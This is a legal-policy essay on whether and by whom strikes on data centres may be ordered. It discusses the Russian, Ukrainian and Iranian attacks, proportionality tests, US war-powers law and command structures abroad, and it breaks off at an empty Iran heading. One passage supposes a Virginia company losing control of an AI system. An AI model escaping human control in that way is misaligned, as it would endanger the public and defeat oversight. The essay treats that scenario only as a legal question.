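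Timing an attack carefully protects some civilians more than others. Schmitt notes that Ukraine may have chosen to hit warehouses of the online retailer Wildberries in the early morning because fewer workers would be there. Attacking a data centre at night would also endanger fewer staff, but it would not protect hospital patients whose care depends on the servers at all hours.

Article 57 also requires "effective advance warning" of attacks that may affect civilians, "unless circumstances do not permit". A warning could let technicians leave and hospitals switch to other systems. But the enemy's army could use the same time to move its computing work elsewhere, so the commander may have a good reason not to give one. That reason is weaker if the aim is to destroy hardware that nobody can move in time.

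Iran's published target list probably does not meet this standard, because it gave no times and left every company on it uncertain for weeks. Even a precise warning would not have made a civilian data centre a lawful target.

### Proportionality

The attacker assesses proportionality last because the test applies only to military objectives. It must weigh the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage against the military advantage, and the law gives no formula for comparing them. The comparison is unusually hard for data centres because much of the harm may occur in other cities or countries.

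#### Backups

If Corvia's army keeps copies of its data at three other sites, destroying one site gains Arden little. According to the Just Security analysis, the advantage would still be definite, only small. Alcala and Nasu think it might not meet the standard, in which case the building would not be a military objective and attacking it would be unlawful however little civilian harm was expected. The two views will usually lead to similar results, because a very small advantage cannot justify much civilian harm.

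Civilian backups reduce the harm that counts against an attack, as the Ukrainian company MiroHost's reserve capacity abroad did, but an attacker cannot assume that everyone has them. Abuwasel (2026), in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, explains that the March attacks badly damaged two of the three "availability zones" in Amazon's UAE region. Cloud companies keep these zones apart so that one can take over if another fails, but standard backup arrangements failed because two were down at once. Two strikes together can therefore cause much more than twice the harm of one, so a commander who approves them as a single plan should assess their combined harm.

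#### Lost services

Under both views of shared buildings, the attacker must count foreseeable indirect death, injury or physical damage, but not inconvenience. According to the Just Security analysis, difficulty accessing a bank account in Dubai would count only if it eventually led to physical harm, such as severe hunger. It remains unsettled whether the loss of a system's function counts when nothing is physically damaged and nobody is hurt.

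The effects of the strikes on Yandex ranged from inconvenient to dangerous. *Data centre warfare* (2026), by DIESL, a research group at Aalto University, reports that the outages reached taxi apps, digital wallets, airport websites and glucose monitors. A longer wait for a taxi is an inconvenience, but a diabetic who loses blood sugar warnings may be injured. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that alerts about incoming missiles and drones depend on the networks Russia was attacking, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*. If he is right, Russia could easily foresee that silencing the alerts would lead to deaths, because it launches the missiles and drones.

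Other effects are much harder to predict, because cloud companies rarely disclose which services run in which building. Abuwasel notes that many firms with no real presence in the Middle East discovered only after the March attacks that their work passed through the region. A commander cannot foresee the effects on firms that did not know this themselves, but one who knows that a public cloud serves a whole country can expect hospitals and emergency services to be among its users, and should try to find out whether they are.

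#### Data

Governments disagree about whether data, such as the files some Amazon customers permanently lost, is an "object" that these rules protect. Israel says only tangible things are objects. Denmark and Chile broadly agree, although Denmark would treat destroying data as an attack if it foreseeably caused injury, death or physical damage. Finland, Germany, Norway, Romania and Costa Rica say the rules protect civilian data. Costa Rica argues that the same records were protected when they were on paper, and the ICRC finds it hard to believe that the law would leave essential civilian data unprotected today.

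The dispute over whether data counts as an object affects only part of the legal assessment of a missile strike, since the servers are physical objects either way. It can decide the legality of a cyber operation that erases a tax archive without damaging equipment. On Israel's view, the ban on attacking civilian objects would not cover that operation unless it was likely to cause physical harm.

### Corvia's data centre under both views

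Suppose Corvia's data centre is one 50 MW building in an industrial district. The army uses 10% of the computing to find Ardenian artillery in drone images. Hospitals and banks use 40%, and a private company uses the remaining 50% to train a civilian model. Arden has intercepted the army's traffic for a month and is confident about the military share.

Arden's planners expect that a missile strike at night would stop the army's image analysis for three days, until the army moved it to another site. They expect the strike to kill about four of the night staff. One hospital has no backup, and they expect about ten of its patients to die as a result.

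The building passes the two-part test on either view. The army is using it now, and depriving the army of image analysis for three days is a definite advantage if Arden is about to attack. The test sets no minimum share of military use, so 10% is enough. The table shows what counts on the civilian side of the comparison under each view.

| Expected harm | United States and Israel | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
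| Deaths among the night staff | Counts | Counts |
| Deaths among patients after hospital systems fail | Counts if foreseeable | Counts if foreseeable |
| Damage to neighbouring civilian buildings | Counts | Counts |
| Destruction of servers in purely civilian use | Does not count | Counts if Arden can identify them |
| Loss of the civilian data on those servers | Does not count | Counts if data is an object |
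| A day without access to bank accounts | Does not count | Does not count |

Servers typically cost $30 billion per gigawatt, so the hardware in the building is worth about $1.5 billion. If the army uses only its own machines, Arden must, on the ICRC's view, weigh the civilian 90%, worth $1.35 billion. If the army's work moves between servers, Arden may be unable to identify any server as purely civilian, and the two views then differ less.

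Even so, the fourteen expected deaths count on both views, and they may be enough to decide whether the strike is excessive. If the delay would protect thousands of Ardenian soldiers during an offensive, a reasonable commander could find the harm not excessive. In a quiet week at the front, stopping image analysis for three days would be a poor justification for killing ten patients. If the army could resume its work elsewhere within an hour, the strike would almost certainly be excessive on both views.

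Now suppose the hospital has a working backup, a warning has emptied the building and nothing nearby would be damaged. On the US and Israeli view, almost no civilian harm would count against the strike, so it would be lawful. The ICRC would still ask whether a three-day delay justified destroying $1.35 billion of civilian equipment.

The difference also affects which precautions Arden must take. Suppose Arden's cyber unit could block the army's access for the same three days without affecting anyone else's. In the original case, both views require Arden to use that method if it is feasible, because it would save fourteen people. In the second case, where the hospital's backup prevents those deaths, only the ICRC's view requires it.

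### Power stations, water and nuclear plants

A power station that supplies a data centre may be attacked only if the station itself passes the two-part test. It can be a military objective even if nearly all of its electricity goes to civilians, provided that the rest contributes effectively to military action. Attacking it will often harm civilians far more than attacking the data centre would, because the loss of power can stop hospital care, water purification and sewage treatment. According to The Independent's *Ukraine says Russia is illegally targeting the power grid*, the ICRC regards the parts of an energy system that provide essential services to civilians as civilian objects in principle.

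In 2024 judges at the International Criminal Court applied these rules to Russian strikes on Ukraine's electricity system and issued arrest warrants for Sergei Shoigu, a former defence minister, and Valery Gerasimov, Russia's most senior military officer. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes were directed against civilian objects, and that even if some installations were military objectives, the expected civilian harm would have been clearly excessive. A warrant is not a conviction, and Russia rejects the court's authority. But the finding shows how a senior official could face prosecution even for a strike on a power station with some military use.

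Article 56 of the Protocol gives nuclear power stations, dams and dykes stronger protection. Parties may not attack them, even when they are military objectives, if the attack may release radiation or floodwater and cause severe civilian losses. A nuclear station loses this protection only if it supplies electricity in regular, significant and direct support of military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to stop that support. The article also covers military objectives nearby. If an army rented space in a data centre beside a reactor, the data centre could become a military objective, but an attacker would still have to rule out damage to the reactor or meet a similarly narrow exception. States outside the Protocol, such as the United States, Israel and Iran, have a looser customary duty to take "particular care" in such attacks.

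Article 54 separately prohibits attacks on objects that civilians need to survive, such as drinking-water installations, when the purpose is to deprive civilians of what those objects provide. Moffet and Travers suggest that this rule may also restrict attacks on data centres whose software runs desalination plants, which supply about 90% of Kuwait's drinking water. The argument is strong if the attacker means to cut off the water. If the attacker is targeting an army's servers and the water stops as a side effect, proportionality is the more natural test.

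### The Russian and Ukrainian reasons

*Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines four legal questions raised by the Russian and Ukrainian attacks. Russia's defence of its attacks is closer to the legal test than Ukraine's defence of its own. Russia's Defence Ministry named a military use for most of the sites Russia hit. If some of those sites processed intelligence for Ukraine's forces, as the ministry claimed, they made an effective contribution to military action. Sybiha called the networks Russia was hitting crucial civilian infrastructure and denied that they were a military target.

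Russia's case weakens when its supporters explain the wider aim. Rustem Klupov, a retired Russian colonel, said in Sputnik's *Russia Strikes Data Centers to Cripple Digital Backbone of Ukraine’s Military Command* (2026) that the strikes would disrupt the foundations of the state, the armed forces and the economy, and affect Ukraine's approach to negotiations. Only the effect on the armed forces can count as a military advantage. Klupov does not speak for the ministry, but his account resembles the Institute for the Study of War's assessment that Russia wanted to weaken the economy.

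President Zelensky's main explanation, that Ukraine responds in kind, does not address either part of the test. ANNA News, a pro-Russian outlet, reports Milanovic and Schmitt as saying that Ukraine has not shown that the Russian data centres were in military use and that its strikes may therefore have been unlawful. The outlet has an obvious interest in promoting that half of the argument, but the point is consistent with Ukraine's public statements. Joseph Jarnecki, a researcher at RUSI, also thinks the strikes probably broke the law, according to mitk.am.

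Ukraine may have better grounds for the Sasovo strike than it has published. The law requires a commander to have enough information before the attack, but does not require the government to release it. Kubo Mačák, an expert on the law of armed conflict whom mitk.am also quotes, says there may be grounds for treating a data centre as a military objective if the attacker knows that it stores military intelligence or powers military AI tools. If Ukraine had such evidence about Sasovo, a wish to retaliate would not make the strike unlawful.

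CNA's *Ukraine’s drone strikes on Russian data centres* discusses Zelensky's disputed claim about social media. Even if the claim were true, it would not help Ukraine much, because a drop in Russian disinformation is not obviously a military advantage. France accepts that a propaganda centre may be a military objective if it spreads instructions connected with the fighting, but such instructions are a much narrower category than political disinformation.

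#### Revenue for the war

Ukraine has defended some strikes on other targets by pointing to the Russian war economy. Its attacks on oil facilities aimed at state revenue as well as military supplies, according to the Public International Law & Policy Group's *International Humanitarian Law in Focus* (2025). After the Wildberries strikes, Zelensky first said the warehouses supplied parts for drones and navigation equipment. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* describes how the justification then shifted to the company's activities and to a campaign of "long-range sanctions". Ukrainian analysts close to the campaign said one aim was to reduce the Russian state budget that pays for the war.

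The American reading of the military-objective test supports this argument because it includes objects that sustain the enemy's ability to fight. The standard American example is oil whose export pays for the war. Most states and legal scholars reject that reading because the link between tax revenue and military action is too remote. They would still allow an attack on a refinery that supplies fuel to the army, whatever money it also earns.

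Yandex and Sberbank also contribute to an economy that finances the war, but on the majority view this does not make them lawful targets. It is doubtful that it does even on the American view, because a search engine's taxes fund the war less directly than oil exports do. A government that accepted this argument would also struggle to object when an enemy bombed its own cloud companies, since they pay taxes too.

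#### Response in kind

A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act of war done to make the enemy stop its own violations. Article 52(1) of the Protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects, and both Russia and Ukraine have accepted that rule. Even if every Russian strike on a Ukrainian data centre were unlawful, Ukraine could not lawfully respond by destroying a civilian data centre in Russia. It could strike a data centre that was a military objective, but it would not need to justify that strike as a reprisal.

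The law is less clear for states outside the Protocol, and the United States disputes that customary law bans reprisals against civilian objects. Customary law still sets strict conditions for any reprisal. The victim state must first demand that the violations stop, try other ways of stopping them, warn the enemy and give it a chance to comply. The reprisal must be proportionate, and only a very senior authority may approve it. A field commander who destroys a data centre because the enemy destroyed one the day before does not meet these conditions.

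Only the state that suffered the violation may take reprisals, and only against the state responsible. Iran therefore could not justify hitting data centres in the UAE as a reprisal for unlawful American strikes on Iran, even though an American company owned the buildings.

### The defender's duty

States must also protect their own civilians from the effects of attacks. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) points out that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the danger to civilians once war begins. Article 58 of the Protocol requires parties to keep military objectives and civilians apart as far as feasible. For data centres, that means deciding, before anyone signs the contract, whether an army's systems may share a building with those of hospitals.

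The Just Security analysis of the Amazon strikes describes several ways to separate military from civilian computing. The safest is to give the armed forces their own data centres. South Korea has a separate centre for sensitive defence documents and plans, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian data and services were unaffected. An army that needs commercial technology can put it in separate buildings. Amazon makes self-contained modular data centres for the US Defense Department that can work apart from Amazon's public cloud. If sharing is unavoidable, a government can at least keep military work out of data centres that support health care or banking.

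Governments have reasons to keep military systems in shared data centres. Israel argues that commercial clouds give its forces advanced chips and storage that state-owned data centres could not provide. The duty to separate military systems from civilian ones extends only to what is feasible, and a state may consider the success of its military operations when judging feasibility. Moffet and Travers want a firmer rule and compare a shared data centre to a munitions factory in a residential district. The comparison fits when an army's targeting software runs beside hospital systems, but it fits less well when the army runs only its payroll there.

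Backups and physical protection also help. DIESL reports that Ukraine moved critical government and banking work abroad in 2022, while Russia's data policies and Western sanctions concentrated Russian critical work inside Russia. Operators can shield generators and ventilation equipment with screens, as Stokel-Walker notes, though most industry standards focus on keeping intruders out rather than stopping drones.

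If Corvia ignores all this and leaves its army's servers beside the hospital's, it breaks its own duty, but the patients keep their protection. Arden must still count their expected deaths before it approves the strike.

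## Who may order a conventional strike in the United States

In the United States, either the president or an officer several levels below may approve a strike on a data centre, depending mainly on whether the country is already fighting the state concerned and how much authority the president has delegated. A peacetime strike raises a further difficulty, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. This section covers conventional weapons, since nuclear orders and covert or cyber operations follow other procedures.

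### From the president to the unit that fires

By statute, the chain of command runs from the president to the secretary of defense, and then to the head of a combatant command. Each combatant command is a headquarters that controls American forces in one region or for one function. Indo-Pacific Command would carry out a strike in China, and Central Command would carry out one in Iran. The combatant commander passes the order to a subordinate who controls the aircraft or ships, and that officer gives it to a unit such as a bomber squadron or a destroyer. When American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the head of Central Command was in charge, although the bombers flew from Missouri.

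The secretary of defense can approve operations within the limits the president sets but cannot veto the president's orders. If the secretary refuses to pass on an order, the president can dismiss the secretary or send the order by another route, since the statute lets the president change the chain of command.

The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is the highest-ranking military officer and the president's principal military adviser, but is outside the chain of command. The chairman's staff draft orders, and the president may send them through the chairman, so outsiders easily mistake the chairman for a commander. The chairman can warn that a strike will fail or start a wider war, but has no authority to approve it, stop it or command the forces that carry it out. The president can dismiss the chairman, as Donald Trump did with General Charles Q. Brown in February 2025.

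### Who approves the target

In peacetime, the president would have to order a strike on a foreign data centre, because no commander has standing authority to destroy one. Commanders may defend their forces against an attack that has begun or is clearly coming, but a company training a model does not pose that kind of threat.

During a war the president usually approves the aims of a campaign and the types of target, and leaves most individual targets to commanders. Intelligence staff establish what each site does for the enemy, while other specialists choose a weapon and estimate civilian harm. Planners keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, and a restricted list of targets that need special limits or higher approval. A data centre shared by an army and a hospital would fit the restricted list. A commander with broad delegated authority might approve a strike on a purely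 military data centre without seeking approval from Washington.

Expected civilian deaths can also determine how senior the approving official must be. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed approval from Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved them all. Such a threshold makes a senior official answerable for the decision, but it may not prevent many strikes. The planned attack on Corvia's data centre, with fourteen expected deaths, would not have needed Rumsfeld's approval under this rule.

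Judge advocates, the military's lawyers, review planned targets. A statute forbids anyone in the Defense Department from interfering with their independent advice to commanders. The department's general counsel and the lawyer for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise on the most sensitive operations.

The loss of a data centre may do the most harm in a hospital in another city, but estimates of civilian harm usually focus on blast and fragments near the building. The Defense Department's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm addressed this gap by providing for teams of intelligence analysts, infrastructure specialists and engineers to advise commanders. In 2025 the department moved to close both the office that ran the programme and the associated Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, although a statute requires the centre to exist.

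In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the senior lawyers of the army and air force, and said he did not want lawyers to be roadblocks to the president's orders. Later that year he approved lending up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges. The law of armed conflict has not changed, but commanders now probably have less help tracing what depends on a data centre. A lawyer who objects to a strike probably also has more reason to fear for their career.

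### Orders that a service member must refuse

American military law presumes that an order is lawful and punishes disobedience. It also rejects obedience as a defence if the accused knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known. For example, a soldier must refuse an order to shoot prisoners.

An order to fire at a data centre will seldom be so clear. The crew of a destroyer receives coordinates and a launch time, and cannot check who uses the servers. But an officer who has read the intelligence file has strong grounds to refuse if it shows no military use and the only reason for the attack is that the enemy destroyed an American data centre. The exception is when the government has met the strict conditions for a reprisal.

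The duty to disobey unlawful orders offers little protection to someone who thinks the war itself is illegal. Military courts have rejected the defence that a deployment lacked proper authority under the Constitution or the UN Charter. An officer who refused to fire at a Chinese data centre in peacetime because the strike would breach the Charter could therefore be convicted.

In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress with military or intelligence backgrounds released a video reminding troops that they can refuse illegal orders. Trump called the video seditious, and the Defense Department opened a review of one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain.

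### What Congress can require

The Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief, while Congress declares war and pays for the armed forces. Congress last declared war in 1942. Since then it has sometimes passed an authorisation for the use of military force, but presidents of both parties have also fought without one. Lawyers broadly agree that a president may repel a sudden attack, but disagree about when a president may start the fighting. Jack Goldsmith, who once served in the Justice Department office that advises presidents on this question, calls the constitutional law of war powers "inscrutable" in *Was the Iran Strike Constitutional?*, published in the newsletter Executive Functions, and says he does not know whether the 2025 strikes on Iran were constitutional.

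Congress tried to regain some control in 1973 with the War Powers Resolution. *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (Anderson, 2026), a Lawfare article by a former State Department lawyer, explains the resolution's deadlines. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation where circumstances clearly indicate that hostilities are imminent. The president must stop using those forces within 60 days of the date the report was submitted or due, whichever is earlier, unless Congress has authorised the operation. The president can extend this deadline by up to 30 days by certifying that the troops need the time to withdraw safely.

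The president's report to Congress must state the legal authority for the decision, according to the Congressional Research Service. ABC News (2026) explains that the 60 days give Congress time to decide what to do about an unauthorised operation. They do not give the president permission to fight.

The War Powers Resolution does little to restrain a single missile strike. The missiles would land before the president had to report to Congress, and the 60-day limit on hostilities would matter only if the other side fought back. The resolution also requires the president to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance", but a president can claim that secrecy made this impossible. The main legal check on a single strike against a data centre is therefore the executive branch's own view of when a president needs Congress's approval.

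### The Justice Department's test

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the part of the Justice Department whose legal advice normally binds the executive branch, holds that a president may use force without Congress if the operation serves an important national interest and its expected nature, scope and duration do not amount to war in the constitutional sense. In a 2011 opinion on Libya, OLC reserved the word "war" for prolonged and substantial fighting, usually with serious risk to American personnel over a long period. In 2018 it approved strikes on three Syrian chemical-weapons sites, partly because the operation was short, used no ground troops and included steps to avoid escalation.

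Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran* calls these opinions "famously promiscuously permissive". It says the only restriction on presidents that the office has acknowledged is the limit on nature, scope and duration, which courts have never helped to define.

The office also approved the operation of 3 January 2026 in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Just Security concluded from the evidence in the opinion that the office's lawyers could easily have advised against the operation. The opinion follows a 1989 view that the UN Charter does not by itself limit the president's constitutional authority. Brookings' *Using military force in Iran* reports that Christopher Fonzone, a former head of the office, found the reasoning for that view thin. But while the office holds this view, a president can order a preventive strike that breaches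 the Charter but, in the office's opinion, does not break American law.

#### The same strike in two countries

Suppose the president wants to destroy a data centre in a weak state with one night of cruise missiles. The state has no long-range weapons and no American troops are nearby, so it could do little to retaliate. The OLC has previously accepted regional stability as a national interest, so it would very probably also accept preventing a hostile government from gaining a dangerous AI system. The operation would be short and would closely resemble the 2018 strikes in Syria, so the OLC would almost certainly approve it.

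If the site were in China, the national interest would be at least as strong and the attack would use the same number of missiles, but the test depends on the hostilities that officials expect. China has nuclear weapons and can hit American bases in Japan and Guam. A realistic forecast would have to include Chinese retaliation and an American reply, so war would be a likely result. Applied fairly, the test would require the president to get Congress's approval first.

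A government lawyer could argue instead that the president needs no authorisation for the strike. It would be limited by design, the United States could tell China so, and if China retaliated anyway, the president would be repelling an attack, which needs no authorisation. That argument would remove most of the limit on the president's power to start a war, since a president could begin almost any war by keeping the first strike small. It would also rely on a forecast of China's reaction from an administration that already wants to strike.

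### Iran as a test of the system

Trump reported the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites to Congress on 23 June 2025, the day after the attack, and a ceasefire followed on 24 June. On 27 June the Senate rejected a resolution to restrain him, by 47 votes to 53. The fighting ended long before it could reach the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit. Executive Functions' *Law and Process in the Iran Attack* argues that the Constitution divides authority over war and cannot have been meant to create a system in which "One person decides".

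The campaign that began on 28 February 2026 was far larger. Trump first predicted that it would last four to five weeks, but by September it had lasted more than six months, according to CBS News' *House votes to limit Trump's power to strike Iran for 3rd time*. If officials used a similar forecast to judge whether the operation would amount to war, that forecast was badly wrong. In *Letter to OLC* (2026), from Sen. Kelly's office, senators asked Trump to publish any Justice Department opinion that justified going to war without authorisation.

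Trump reported the strikes on Iran to Congress on 2 March, within the 48-hour deadline. Both chambers rejected measures to require congressional approval that week. KIOS's *House rejects measure to constrain Trump's authorities in Iran* (2026) describes the House vote as largely along party lines.

#### When the 60 days ran out

The 60-day deadline, counted from the report, was 1 May. That day Trump wrote to Congress that the two sides had not exchanged fire since a ceasefire on 7 April and that the hostilities had therefore "terminated". On this reading, a ceasefire ends the 60-day period and any later fighting starts a new one.

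Earlier presidents had made similar claims, but Anderson points out that they usually did so for episodes they could plausibly call separate, such as President Biden's air strikes on militias in Iraq and Syria. In April 2026 the US Navy was still blockading Iranian ports, Trump was threatening to resume the war, and on 19 April the Navy disabled an Iranian-flagged ship with gunfire. The president must file the 48-hour report, which starts the clock, when hostilities are imminent or under way, so a pause in the shooting does not obviously end the president's duty.

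Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* rejects the administration's argument. Executive Functions' *Trump's Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy* gives a milder verdict in its title but calls the claim about the exchange of fire highly misleading. POGO's *The War Clock Never Stopped* notes that the argument also conflicts with the State Department's claim in late April that the earlier conflict with Iran had never ended. The government treated a few weeks of ceasefire as the end of hostilities when answering Congress, even though it counted months of relative quiet as part of one conflict when justifying the war abroad.

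Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced on 5 May that the original operation was over. Fighting resumed on 7 July, and Trump sent Congress a new notice, which POGO dates to 10 July. The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026) reports that the notice opened another 60-day window. That window would have closed around 8 September, and Congress had still not authorised the fighting. In September Vice President JD Vance said "I wouldn't call it a war right now", according to the L.A. Times' *Trump calls it a war, then a 'military conflict.'* (2026). Officials argued that the fighting had become less intense.

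Anderson thinks the limit still has some effect, because presidents adjust their operations to fit the reading of the law they adopt. Anderson may be partly right, but it is hard to credit the law with the April ceasefire, which came more than three weeks before the deadline.

#### The votes

Congress can try to end a war with two kinds of resolution. A joint resolution has the force of law, but the president can veto it, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A concurrent resolution needs only a majority in each chamber and doesn't go to the president. The War Powers Resolution makes it binding, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, *INS v. Chadha*, left that provision in serious doubt.

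On 23 June 2026 the Senate, with four Republicans in support, adopted a concurrent resolution already passed by the House that directed Trump to remove forces from the war with Iran. NPR's *In symbolic vote, Congress directs Trump to remove forces from Iran war* (2026) describes it as not legally binding. Both chambers had passed joint resolutions to withdraw forces from hostilities in Yemen in 2019 and with Iran in 2020, but Trump vetoed them. The 2026 measure was the first such concurrent resolution to pass both chambers, and he could not veto it. The resolution (U.S. Congress, 2026) exempted forces needed to defend the country or an ally from imminent attack. A president could use a similar exception to justify striking a data centre if officials were willing to call the danger imminent.

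Republican senators changed course the next day, after Trump berated them at a private lunch (WFTV's *Senate Republicans block latest Democratic effort to end the war in Iran*). Trump ignored the resolution, as Murray notes in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran*. When the House passed another resolution in July, the White House replied that such measures lack the force of law and that the president has constitutional authority to defend the country from Iran (KIRO 7's *House again passes a resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran*).

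The table lists the closest and most important votes of 2026. Yes votes, which come first, supported limiting or ending the war.

| Date | Chamber | Votes | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March | House | 212–219 | Failed | KIOS |
| 16 April | House | 213–214 | Failed | Anderson |
| 30 April | Senate | 47–50 | Failed | Anderson |
| 23 June | Senate | 50–48 | Adopted, after the House | NPR |
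| 23 July | House | 214–208 | Passed | KIRO 7 |
| 23 July | Senate | 47–49 | Failed | KIRO 7 |
| 15 September | House | 220–204 | Passed | CBS News |
| 24 September | Senate | 49–50 | Failed | Murray |
| 19 November | Senate | 48–51 | Failed | Murray |

The November vote came after Republicans had lost heavily in the midterm elections. Thom Tillis, a Republican who had supported the September measure, opposed this one. He told CBS News that it was "just a statement from Congress" and that he preferred to use the funding process (*Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*).

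Control over funding gives Congress more power over a long war than over a single strike. The Congressional Budget Office put the direct cost of the Iran war at about $38 billion by 1 August. Anderson explains that Congress can attach limits to large defence bills that a president cannot easily veto. Finucane and Bridgeman (2026), in *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, urge firmer action by Congress. A single strike would use missiles that the armed forces already own, so Congress could not stop it by refusing money afterwards and would have to forbid it in advance.

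As of December 2026, no publicly known bill, presidential directive or congressional hearing explicitly addresses American strikes on AI facilities. A president who wanted to bomb a data centre would therefore be subject to the general rules for conventional strikes and face no legal hurdle specific to AI.

### Why courts rarely intervene

Federal judges have dismissed earlier lawsuits over the 60-day limit without deciding whether the president broke the law. They have often treated disputes over war as political questions for Congress and the president to settle. Some have also said they have nothing to decide until Congress as a whole clearly opposes the president. Anderson thinks the political-question argument is now weaker, because the Supreme Court held in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012) that courts must decide whether a president has violated a statute, even in foreign affairs.

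A plaintiff must also have standing, meaning a concrete injury that a court could remedy. Individual members of Congress usually lack it when the injury is to Congress as a whole. Soldiers facing deployment have a better claim to standing, which some courts accepted during the Vietnam War. But a soldier may fear that suing would hurt their career, and the military can end the case by reassigning them. Anderson suggests that states might sue over costs such as refunding tuition to students the military calls up.

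The case for a lawsuit was strongest after the June resolution, because both chambers had clearly opposed the war. In July the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee proposed that the House sue Trump, according to Common Dreams' *'We Are in a Constitutional Crisis'*. The Senate's later votes weakened the case, because a judge could no longer be sure what Congress wanted. A lawsuit over a single strike on a data centre would be even less likely to succeed, because the attack would be over before a judge could hear the case.

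### A data centre on American soil

If a company in Virginia lost control of an AI system, the president could not rely on the precedents for strikes abroad. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 forbids using federal troops to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress authorises it. The main exception, the Insurrection Act, lets the president use troops against a rebellion, or where unlawful resistance makes it impractical to enforce federal law through the courts. A company's refusal to obey a regulator would not normally qualify.

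The Constitution also protects the owner's property. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authorisation from Congress, even though he said the Korean War depended on their output. The government would normally obtain a court order and send federal agents, or have the power company disconnect the site. A governor could also use the state's National Guard if state law allowed it.

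The president would have a better case for using troops if an enemy force had captured the data centre, or if the system there was causing deaths and nobody could switch it off in time. The owner might then receive no compensation. In another 1952 case, *United States v. Caltex*, the Supreme Court denied payment to oil companies whose depots in Manila the US Army had destroyed to keep them from advancing Japanese forces. Because that ruling concerned a battlefield, it would give a president little support for destroying an American company's computers in peacetime.

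## Who may order a conventional strike in other states

The American rules are unusually public. In most other countries, outsiders can read the constitution but must infer the practice from past wars and leaders' remarks. Russia, Ukraine and Iran are relevant here because they have all attacked data centres. Israel has bombed other countries' nuclear reactors to prevent a future danger, and China is the United States' main rival in AI. Britain is relevant because it lent its bases to a war it had declined to join.

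### China

The Central Military Commission commands China's armed forces. Its chairman, Xi Jinping, makes the final decisions, and the other members advise him. The commission is formally two bodies, one of the Communist Party and one of the state, normally with the same members. An order to strike a foreign data centre would probably go to one of five regional theatre commands or to the Rocket Force, which operates most of China's land-based missiles.

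China's legislature, the National People's Congress, has the formal power to decide on war and peace. Between its annual sessions, its Standing Committee may proclaim a state of war if another country attacks China or a defence treaty requires it. These provisions do not clearly require a vote on a single strike, and China fought Vietnam in 1979 without declaring war.

Recent purges suggest the legislature follows the party. The authorities placed two top generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, under investigation in January 2026, but the Standing Committee stripped them of their state commission titles only in August, according to The Free Press Journal's *Xi Jinping Cleanses High Command*. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reports that this left two active members, including Xi, on a commission that once had seven.

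The other is General Zhang Shengmin. NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026) reports that the party promoted him to its Politburo in October. He once served in the missile force, but Outlook India's *China’s Politburo Explained* reports that he has worked largely on discipline and internal investigations. Xi could always overrule the commission, but he now has almost nobody on it to warn him that a strike might fail.

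According to The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026), the purges have strengthened Xi's control but raised concerns about readiness for war. Observers cited in CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) said that acting or unconfirmed officers appear to fill many other senior roles. A leader who doubts his commanders has a reason to delay an attack, but an acting officer who has watched five members of the commission fall may hesitate to tell Xi that the intelligence is weak. Public evidence does not show which effect is stronger, or whether any theatre commander may strike abroad without asking Beijing.

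### Russia

The Russian president is supreme commander-in-chief. Orders pass through the defence minister and the General Staff, which plans long-range strikes. Under the constitution, the Federation Council, parliament's upper house, decides whether the president may use the armed forces abroad.

Russia's Federation Council voted unanimously to allow the use of force in Ukraine in March 2014 and in Syria in September 2015. Russian aircraft began bombing Syria on the day of the vote. In February 2022, two days before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the council unanimously passed a resolution that named no country and left the size of the force, its tasks and the area of operations to the president. President Vladimir Putin therefore needs no new vote to strike another Ukrainian data centre, and could argue that he needs none to strike one in a third country.

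Outsiders do not know how much he delegates. The General Staff may ask him to approve individual targets or types of target, or it may only report the results to him.

### Ukraine

Ukraine's president is supreme commander-in-chief and decides on the use of the armed forces if another state attacks the country. The constitution gives parliament the power to approve that decision. Parliament has voted repeatedly to extend martial law during the war, but it does not vote on individual strikes.

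The president chairs the supreme commander's headquarters, usually called the Stavka. This wartime council includes senior commanders, ministers and intelligence chiefs. Its members can object to a plan, but no public evidence suggests that they can overrule the president.

Several Ukrainian organisations launch long-range drones, including the armed forces, military intelligence and the Security Service. President Volodymyr Zelensky personally supervised the Security Service's June 2025 attack on Russian bomber bases, which took more than 18 months to prepare. He evidently follows the largest operations closely, but outsiders cannot tell whether a strike on a data centre would be among them.

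Foreign suppliers have sometimes had a veto over strikes with their weapons. Until November 2024 the United States did not let Ukraine fire American long-range ATACMS missiles into Russia. Ukraine now also builds its own long-range drones, which it can use without such permission.

### Iran

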